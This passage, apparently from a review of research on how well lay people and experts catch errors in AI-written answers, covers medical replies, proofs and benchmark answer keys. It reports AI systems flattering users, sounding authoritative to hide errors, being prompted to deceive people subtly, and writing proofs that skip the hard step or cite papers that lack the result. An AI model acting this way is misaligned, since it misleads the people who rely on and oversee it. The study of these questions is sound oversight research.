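All of these comparisons between models used AI raters. Zhu and colleagues used human raters to check whether the AI raters behaved like people. Nineteen university students who had passed a screening test each judged 16 answers to MATH500 problems, half with the explanation and half without. They had up to four minutes per problem and couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator. Their pay depended mainly on accuracy.

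The students were right 83.6% of the time with the bare answer and 80.9% with the explanation. Each condition had only about 145 verdicts, so the difference is about four verdicts and could easily be chance. It is more surprising that the explanations didn't clearly help. These students could apparently solve most of the problems in their heads, and people who can't might gain more from an explanation or be more easily misled by one.

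Agreement between the students and the AI raters was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This makes the AI raters a usable substitute for students on school-competition mathematics. However, the students' results do not compare weaker models with stronger ones, so they provide little evidence about whether people would miss as many of Grok-4's errors on MMLU-Pro.

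OpenAI compared older and newer models with human experts in HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations released in May 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply to each conversation should include or avoid, and an AI judge scored replies against them. OpenAI also showed physicians the models' replies and asked them to write better ones. The physicians' versions were better than the replies from the September 2024 models, but no better than those from the April 2025 models.

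Physicians' failure to improve the models' replies does not by itself show that they stopped noticing mistakes. A reply may contain no error and perhaps leave little to add. A physician may also correct a wrong dose but, in the same edit, cut a long passage that met three other criteria, so her version scores lower. Or she may overlook the dose but raise the score by adding advice on when to go to hospital.

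The comparison suggests that experts' edits were becoming less useful for improving these replies, which matters to a developer who trains models on such edits. To measure error detection, OpenAI would have needed replies with known mistakes from both generations of models, and a count of how many the physicians corrected. The mistakes would also have to be the models' own, because errors that a researcher plants in a good reply may be easier or harder to spot.

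## Non-experts judging answers they cannot check

Most people who use AI systems, and many who rate them, know far less about the subject than the physicians in OpenAI's HealthBench comparison. They can't confirm an answer from their own knowledge, and looking it up may not help much, so they judge it partly by how it is presented.

### What non-experts can find out

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry intended to be "Google-proof". People with PhDs in the relevant field wrote and validated the questions, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI benchmarks. Skilled non-experts then tried to answer them, with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question.

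If other specialists arrive at the writer's answer, the answer key is probably right. The question is hard for anyone without training in the field if capable outsiders still fail after searching the web.

The specialists scored 65% and the non-experts 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%. LabIndex, another benchmark site, puts the specialists' score at 74% after discounting clear mistakes.

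AI systems now score higher than both groups. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions selected for difficulty and quality, on which specialists scored 81.3%. Vals AI no longer tests new models on GPQA Diamond because scores have levelled off near the top (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026).

A score of 96.3% leaves about seven wrong answers out of 198. LabIndex also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions, or 16, may be invalid. Many of the best models' remaining "errors" could therefore be faults in the questions, so GPQA is now a poor source of real mistakes for people to find.

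### Answering a question and judging an answer

The non-experts' score of 34% doesn't measure how well they would judge someone else's answer. An answer gives them something specific to look up, and its explanation may contain a step they can follow, but it may also persuade them of something false.

The verdict also depends on how much they trust the source. Suppose a non-expert knows the answers to 12% of the questions and learns nothing from the AI system's explanations of the rest:

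| What she does when she can't tell | Right answers accepted | Error detection rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer | 100% | 12% | 0.12 |
| Rejects the answer | 12% | 100% | 0.12 |

A non-expert's trust changes which mistakes she makes but not how well she separates right answers from wrong ones. To improve on 0.12, she has to learn something from the answer itself.

### Length and tone

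*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people learn from an explanation. The 122 participants, recruited online, each saw 40 questions with an AI model's answers and its usual explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some were multiple-choice questions from academic subjects in which most participants had no expertise. Others were short-answer trivia questions, whose answers participants were told not to look up.

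Steyvers and colleagues scored these estimates with the measure that Wang used for AI judges, the chance of rating a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. They scored the model's own confidence, which participants couldn't see, the same way.

| Model | Questions | Participants | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
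| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Participants did only slightly better than chance. The models' internal probabilities contained much more information about which answers were wrong than their explanations conveyed.

In a second experiment, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Participants were most confident after long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, less confident after short ones of 24 to 34 words, and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the longer explanations didn't help them find errors. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

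Participants also had little knowledge of their own to rely on. When they answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answer, they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Two other experiments found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Predicting a model's answer is, however, a different task from judging whether the answer is true. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people checked factual claims. Those with no help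 had low confidence, but those who saw retrieved text or AI explanations had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their verdicts were wrong.

A confident tone can also hide errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told five models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the raters. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response, and the three researchers marked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rate. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out responses in which the model refused to answer:

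| Tone | Responses with errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Most errors the crowdworkers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Usual | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is calculated as if every response the crowdworkers marked contained an error. Their actual error detection rates were probably lower, since some of those responses may have been correct. The authoritative responses contained more errors than the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported fewer errors in them.

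The crowdworkers could do some checking, and their instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60p per pair of responses, at a typical rate of more than £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes on each pair.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers' figures imply that they checked only about 50 to 60 responses for each tone, and that the cautious ones contained perhaps six errors in total. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which may have made some of their errors easier to find. Complicated language had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported, so any bias towards sophisticated-sounding prose seems to have had more to do with its confidence than its complexity.

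*Plausibility as Failure* describes similar habits in more detail, although the study had only three evaluators and two analysts, all academic researchers, and measured no effect sizes. The evaluators assessed four chatbots on questions about current events, everyday problems and things that didn't exist. They gave credit for long answers, formal structure and many references, often without checking whether the references were relevant or real. When a question asked for one example and a chatbot gave one, an evaluator complained that several existed.

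In one case, Gemini was right that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education didn't exist, but it then generated a speculative list of changes UNESCO had made in the field. None of the evaluators reported a problem with the list, even though they were researchers who knew the experiment's purpose. A lack of expertise may therefore not be the only reason people miss faults in a well-presented answer.

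### Agreement and persuasive falsehoods

Lay raters may do better when they can compare a wrong answer with a right one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. For each, crowdworkers chose between a reply that agreed with the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. Five people judged each pair without looking anything up.

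The raters usually preferred the truthful reply, though less reliably for the harder misconceptions. This is a fairly good result, because the researchers had made the false replies unusually persuasive. They told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used a reward model to choose the best one.

The decline on harder misconceptions is more difficult to interpret. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by how likely Claude 2 rated them to be true, so the hardest group is also the most likely to contain claims that are partly true. That group includes the claim that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing", which is at least partly a matter of opinion. They acknowledge that some of the supposed misconceptions may be factual. A rater who preferred a reply agreeing with one of these claims might not have been fooled.

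The raters also didn't hold the mistaken beliefs, so the experiment tested whether they could resist a persuasive argument, not whether they liked being told they were right. Sharma and colleagues studied agreement in a separate analysis of 15,000 pairs of chatbot replies that people had already compared. A reply's agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors that people would prefer it. But no single feature changed the probability that people would prefer a reply by more than about six percentage points, and truthful replies had an advantage too.

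People seem to prefer replies that agree with them, but preferring such a reply over one that disagrees is not always a mistake. Experiments in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that users rate sycophantic replies as higher in quality and place more trust in the models that give them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human preferences and takes into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

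### Medical advice

People often ask medical questions whose answers they can't check. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; later published in *NEJM AI*) used 150 questions from an online forum where doctors answer the public. GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered the same questions, and four physicians rated the accuracy of its answers. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read 10 answers without knowing who had written them.

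| Source of answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The public trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers. The comparison between low-accuracy and high-accuracy AI answers is more relevant to error detection. Participants accepted 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones, which gives a Youden's J of only 0.08 if the high-accuracy answers count as right and the low-accuracy ones as wrong.

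However, the "low accuracy" answers weren't necessarily wrong, since an answer could fall into that group if one physician called it accurate and three said "maybe". The physicians also seem to have known that they were rating AI answers, which may have made them harsher. When Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to rate AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, the accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. The figures may therefore understate how well the public judged the answers.

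The doctors' answers were also not a very demanding standard. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, points out that doctors generally answer questions on the forum voluntarily and may not have been trying to write the best possible reply. One of the published examples contains several misspellings. Answers from the three sources were similar in length, but participants found the AI answers easier to understand, which may partly explain why they trusted them.

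### Old habits and better models

These experiments suggest that people already relied on presentation when models were much weaker. The public found GPT-3's answers convincing, and Hosking and colleagues changed how many errors crowdworkers reported by changing only the models' tone. People's accuracy may therefore fall without any change in their habits, if better models write more of the kind of answer that people already tend to accept.

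Zhou, Xu and colleagues compared 15 models and found that weak models' wrong answers often contradicted themselves. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would have caught many of these errors by rejecting clumsy answers. This stops working once wrong answers are as well written as right ones.

For example, suppose a rater always accepts 90% of polished answers and 30% of clumsy ones. An older model writes clumsily in half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, while a newer model's answers are all polished:

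| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.24 | 0 |

The rater has the same habits and knowledge in both cases, but she can no longer tell the newer model's right answers from its wrong ones.

None of the experiments with lay raters tests this explanation directly. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study were about equally poor at judging all three models, but each model answered a different set of questions, which the researchers chose to cover a similar range of model confidence. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, possibly because the tasks were harder or the evaluators were tired.

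Preference training might also push models toward answers that suit these habits. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere when people rated their responses as equally good. They treat this as preliminary evidence because the two models differed in other ways.

A better test would show lay raters wrong answers that a weaker and a stronger model gave to the same questions, first in their original wording and then rewritten in a common style. If the stronger model's errors were harder to notice only in the original wording, presentation would explain the difference. If they were still harder to notice after rewriting, that would suggest the errors themselves are more plausible.

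People can also use a cue well if it carries real information. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, participants became less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers selected only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although their own answers were no more accurate.

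This approach works only if the model's confidence is a reasonably good indicator of its errors, which it wasn't for the models Zhu and colleagues tested.

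## Experts judging expert-level work

Specialists can check an answer against their own knowledge, so they should depend less on tone and length than lay raters do. When they still accept an error, it may have been too hard for them to detect, they may not have looked closely enough, or they may have trusted the AI system over their own judgment. The cause matters because extra time would help an expert who was rushed but not one who deferred to the AI.

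### Competition proofs

Mathematical proofs are a good test, because specialists usually agree on whether an argument is valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 proofs that six AI models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Every judge had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, or had reached the final stages of selection for it.

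The judges saw the problem, any official solution, and a proof without the model's name. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason, following guidelines on what a correct proof could omit. They could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise, so the corpus may contain too few of the most confusing proofs.

About a tenth of the proofs went to a second judge, and the two verdicts agreed 90.4% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues assume that every judge errs independently with the same probability $p$, so that

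$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904,$$

which gives an error rate of about 5%.

This calculation treats wrongly accepting a proof and wrongly rejecting one as equally likely, but most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Suppose all of them did, a share $w$ of the proofs are wrong, and each judge misses a fraction $f$ of those. Judges then reject $w(1-f)$ of all proofs, which was 57%, and two judges disagree on $2wf(1-f)$, which was 9.6%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives $2f = 0.168$, so judges missed about 8% of the wrong proofs.

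The estimated error detection rate of 92% is probably too high, because when an error fools both judges, they agree and the calculation misses it. A true rate of 92% would be very good, well above what the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment achieved even before the model's preference training.

When two judges disagreed, one had usually found an error that the other missed, so the judges were at least able to find these errors. They plausibly missed some because they were rushed, as the 13 judges gave roughly 5,500 verdicts in four weeks, or about 15 a day each. After the first several hundred proofs, they also received a list of possible problems compiled by OpenAI's o4-mini, so the figures mostly describe experts with some AI help. The judges said the list made them faster and more accurate.

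The judges had little warning that a solution was wrong. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those. Some errors were small, such as an inequality sign flipped without justification in the middle of a sensible-looking derivation. In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck and cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist as support, often where the solution had nothing to do with geometry.

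A correct final answer did not reliably indicate a correct proof. Three of the models had similar accuracy on problems with a final answer, but when the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%. Experiments that use final answers as ground truth would therefore count many of o3's flawed arguments as correct.

### When the experts are the answer key

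University mathematics is harder to grade. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 people with doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The graders spent more than 1,000 hours on over 1,300 proofs by five AI models, about 45 minutes per proof. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven AI judges then graded the same work, and these are the results for three of them:

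| AI judge | Proofs passed | Passed, of those the experts failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

In one graph theory problem, models had to construct a correspondence between two graphs and verify it. The experts commented that the models assumed the result instead, which made the argument circular. The models also ignored the requirement that the graph be connected. In an algorithms problem, the experts noted that models assumed without justification that a graph was finite, which their induction needed in order to end. The experts marked such proofs down heavily, while AI judges often gave credit for a persuasive structure.

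This is good evidence that specialists with enough time can see through a well-presented but empty argument. It doesn't show how many errors they missed, because their verdicts are the gold labels, which makes their error detection rate 100% by construction.

Some of the AI judges' apparent misses may also reflect different standards. The instructions allowed steps that would be trivial to a specialist, but Gonzalez and colleagues found that experts often deducted marks when a model used an advanced theorem instead of a derivation. An AI judge that followed the instructions more literally could have passed some of those proofs without overlooking anything. In complex analysis, however, several AI judges penalised missing steps that the experts accepted.

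*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared human and automatic grading on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 Olympiad-style problems. Experts gave each solution a mark from 0 to 7. The automatic grader, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a reference solution and grading guidelines. Across 14 public models, its average marks had a correlation with the experts' of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

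Luong and colleagues suggest that the automatic grader could identify nuances that people overlook, but they don't say how often this happened. Their detailed examples are of the automatic grader's failures. In one, a model wrongly concluded that $B \ge C$ because $A \ge B$ and $A \ge C$. The human grader gave the solution 0, while the automatic grader described the step as a correct substitution.

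In the other example, a model solved a geometry problem by an unexpected route, using a lemma that was false because it left out a condition. The automatic grader rejected the whole solution, but the human grader gave it 6 out of 7 because adding the condition repaired the argument. Both verdicts are defensible, and an experiment that recorded only "accepted" or "rejected" might have counted the human grader's verdict as a missed error.

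The high correlations don't show which grader is better at finding errors, because they are based on averages over 30 problems, in which individual mistakes largely cancel out. In a harder test, AI judges graded single solutions without a reference solution or guidelines. The most accurate judge chose the same category as the experts (correct, almost, partial or incorrect) only 54% of the time.

### Research-level proofs

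*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on ten problems from current mathematical research whose solutions had never been public. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions that four systems produced. Each solution had at least two referees, who didn't know which system had written it. The specialists did most of the refereeing at a two-day meeting and each handled about three solutions on average, a far lighter workload than in the competition study.

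For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The referees kept noticing that the other solutions worked through routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest one, saying that it followed from "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result.

Such a solution would reassure a reader who judges a proof by its general level of care. A specialist knows where the difficulty lies and can go straight to it, which may be the most useful thing expertise adds. Any mathematician, specialist or not, could discover the false citations, but only by opening the cited paper.

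Nobody has counted the errors these referees missed. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, turned some of the referees' reports into a test for AI judges, with 16 proofs and 24 errors the referees had identified. An AI judge scores well if it finds those errors and raises few other objections. If it found a genuine error that every referee had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm.

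In other projects, experts check only what an AI judge has already flagged. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two team members with mathematical training reviewed 29 proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong. They confirmed 26 errors and cleared the other three proofs, which the judge had rejected for leaving out a case. They also checked 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge had classed as taking a genuinely different route from the human proof. Even if all 18 were sound, as many as 15% of the 371 could still contain errors.

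The clearest measurement of what careful reviewers miss comes from human work rather than AI output. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translates 50 theorems from a leading journal into a formal language that a computer can check. The team reviewed the translations by hand, then had two AI models audit them in three rounds. The audits exposed mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations, which the team confirmed and fixed. In seven other cases, the original journal paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

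Humans wrote all the translations, and human reviewers still missed mistakes in 22% of them. The team evidently knew enough to recognise these mistakes, because they could confirm them once the audit had pointed them out. Experts overlook errors in ordinary human work too, so an error they overlook in an AI-written proof isn't evidence that AI errors are unusually hard to spot.

These mistakes also matter for proofs that a computer has checked. The checker guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) makes this distinction in reviewing assessments of ten sets of results from OpenAI's systems. It finds no surviving confirmed substantive error in the main results, but cautions that human reviewers have not independently reconstructed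 every informal proof. It also describes a correction and, because of it, stresses that reviewers' judgements must remain open to revision.

### The same wrong mark under two labels

Teachers who review automatic grading judge an AI system's assessment of a student's work, not work the AI produced. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on such reviews with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the student deserved.

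In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The outcome was the fairness gap, the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

| Version | Gap, "colleague" label | Gap, "AI" label | Estimated effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50) |
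| Lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (not significant) |

The main result was a 22% larger gap for harsh marks under the AI label, in a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as age, experience and subject. The raw averages differ by about 14%.

The label also accounted for the smaller part of the error. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have had a gap of 3, and even those who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark closed only a little over half of that gap on average. Some may have had their own reasons for not awarding an 8. Teachers commented that illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances affect grading. Some may also not have tried very hard, since the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

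Any teacher could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, so lack of ability can't explain the result. The student's work and the wrong mark were identical under both labels, so the difference in marking must come from how teachers treated the source. Goulas and colleagues describe this as deference to the AI system, but the final marks are also consistent with teachers reading the list less carefully because of the AI label.

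The proposed psychological explanation is less convincing. Goulas and colleagues conclude from ratings teachers gave after grading that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the algorithm as more competent. Yet they report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the human colleague's in both versions. It is still unclear why the label mattered for harsh marks but not lenient ones.

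The experiment suggests that evaluators could become less accurate over time if AI systems' reputation improves, because experts may correct them less often even when the remaining errors are as easy to see as before. It provides no evidence that more sophisticated outputs are harder to judge, since the output never changed. The label's effect was largest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

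### Radiologists who trust too much and too little

In a 2023 mammography experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience, even though radiologists are trained to read the same scans and so are well placed to overrule the AI. Inexperience therefore can't fully explain the errors. Like the teachers, these radiologists were misled by a verdict alone, without a persuasive explanation.

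In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) sometimes gave professional radiologists AI predictions and sometimes gave them extra context about the case. The context improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. This result does not support the conclusion that doctors generally defer to AI.

Radiologists in the study made two mistakes. They gave the AI predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, rather than deferring to them. They also treated the predictions and their own information as statistically independent. A radiologist who makes this second mistake becomes too confident when a harmless shadow looks like disease to both them and the AI system, because they count the agreement as two separate pieces of evidence.

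The second mistake, treating the system's agreement as independent confirmation, may matter more as AI systems improve. An expert who gives a system too little weight loses some of the benefit of its correct verdicts but is partly protected from its wrong ones. The second mistake offers no such protection. It does the most harm when the system's errors resemble the expert's own, and those are also the errors she is least likely to catch unaided.

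### Few comparisons of weaker and stronger models

Several of these projects used models of very different ability. In Gonzalez and colleagues' study, one model passed 100% of the problems on differential equations but only 27% of those in combinatorics, while another passed 86% overall. Yet none of the mathematical studies measures whether experts missed a larger share of the stronger models' errors. They rank the models using the experts' verdicts, which requires treating those verdicts as correct. OpenAI's HealthBench comparison compared older models with newer ones, but it didn't measure error detection either.

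The double-graded proofs in Dekoninck and colleagues' corpus come closest to the necessary data. If judges overlooked more errors in the stronger models' proofs, they should have disagreed more often about those proofs, at least after accounting for how many of each model's proofs were wrong. But judges disagreed on 9.6% of about 500 proofs, which is fewer than 50 disagreements, or about eight per model, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

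The teacher experiment can't fill the gap because its "AI" mark didn't come from a model. A direct test would give specialists wrong proofs of the same theorems from an older and a newer model, without saying which was which. It would also need to confirm the errors independently of the specialists, for example with a computer-checked counterexample to a false step. If the specialists caught a smaller share of the newer model's errors, the difference would be hard to attribute to harder problems or to deference, since the theorems would be the same and the source hidden.

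## Errors that expert review let through in practice

The experts in the previous section had agreed to take part in studies. In ordinary work, an error that a reviewer misses is usually found only if someone happens to check again. Records of these discoveries show what gets past review, but they can't be used to calculate an error detection rate, because they leave out both the errors that reviewers caught and the ones that nobody has found yet.

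### Answer keys that were wrong

Some of the best records of such errors concern gold labels. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked questions from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading AI models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They found faults in 27 of 300 sampled questions from GSM8K, the primary-school mathematics set used in several of the experiments described earlier. In 26 the question was flawed, and in one the answer was wrong. One question mentioned ten stalls of cows and then referred to them as twenty.

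These counts are lower bounds, since the method misses a faulty question if every model agrees with the key. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures, but some failures were real. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen. A developer who blamed the last few per cent of failures on errors in the key would have missed this mistake.

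Benchmarks written by specialists have had more faults. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 questions meant to be too hard for AI systems. Question writers had to show that leading models got their question wrong. Reviewers didn't have to verify an explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, later audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but people have only ever made five atoms of it, and it is probably a solid.

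Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and 15.4% overall. The 18% rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the difference between the two audits may therefore come from how much disagreement each required before flagging a question.

FutureHouse attributes the errors to the incentives given to question writers. Even without those incentives, the requirement that models fail each question would raise the share of faulty questions. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the others. Discarding every question that the models get right leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Better models would raise that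 share further by eliminating more of the sound questions.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the whole benchmark with outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models, and a final decision by their own experts. They approved only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood. They corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, often because settling them required expertise that the team lacked. The table shows how models scored on the text-only questions before and after the corrections:

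| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Questions with a corrected problem or answer, before | The same questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

Many of the 1,143 corrections changed only the explanation. The overall gains are about a quarter of the gains on the questions in the last two columns, which implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a faulty problem or answer.

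After the corrections, every model in the table did at least as well on the repaired questions as on the benchmark as a whole. Perhaps these questions were never especially hard and only seemed so because the answer key was wrong. The corrections may also have drifted towards the models' answers, which the experts could consult. Zhai and colleagues treated those answers as supporting evidence and left the decision to experts, but an expert who has seen a persuasive AI solution runs much the same risk of being misled by it as any other evaluator.

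FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, had a stricter review process. According to systems-analysis.ru, a second mathematician reviewed each problem blind, and an early recheck of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags. The June changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

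A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The final answer is often a single number, and confirming it can take nearly as long as deriving it. Leike's argument that checking is easier than producing therefore barely applies here, at least when the reviewer can't rely on the author's reasoning.

Some of the faults had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded a faulty grader on one of the hardest problems. Regrading showed that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had solved it.

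Reviewers have also missed errors in software benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs from open-source projects and relies on automatic tests to decide whether a model has fixed them. It is called "Verified" because software developers screened the problems, but they missed two kinds of fault. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A 2025 paper, quoted in the discussion below *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, had already described problems with too few tests, which let wrong solutions pass.

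People wrote nearly all of these questions and answer keys, so the errors in them are not evidence that AI outputs are unusually hard to check. The same is true of the mistakes in the formalised Annals theorems.

### When the key is less reliable than the model

Faulty keys also distort the measurements on which the rest of the evidence depends. Suppose a share $e$ of a model's answers are truly wrong, and the key is wrong on a share $k$ of the questions. If the two kinds of mistake are independent and the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key, a perfect evaluator will have a measured error detection rate of

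$$\frac{e}{e + k(1-e)}.$$

The numerator is the share of answers that she rightly rejects. The denominator also includes right answers that the key marks wrong, and she loses credit for accepting those. With a key that is wrong 5% of the time, her results on 1,000 answers would be:

| Model's true error rate | Real errors | Right answers marked wrong | Perfect evaluator's measured error detection rate |
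|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 83% |
| 5% | 50 | 48 | 51% |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 17% |

An evaluator who never makes a mistake can appear to get worse as models improve if her judgments are scored against an answer key that contains errors. Once the model is more reliable than the key, most of her apparent misses are cases where she and the model are right and the key is wrong. An evaluator who shared the key writer's misconceptions would score higher than she does.

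Faulty questions are common enough to affect some of the comparisons described earlier. In Zhu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 made about eight apparent errors on 200 GSM8K questions. At the rate in Vendrow and colleagues' sample, about 18 of those questions would be faulty, so few of the eight errors may have been real. A few bad questions barely change a weak model's figures, so comparing weak and strong models on the same flawed answer key is biased towards finding a decline.

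Checking every disagreement between the model and the answer key would remove much of this bias, but the person checking, like any evaluator, may accept a convincing wrong answer from the model and "correct" a key that was right. Auditors also need to recheck some questions where the model and the key agree, because both may be wrong.

### Proofs announced and withdrawn

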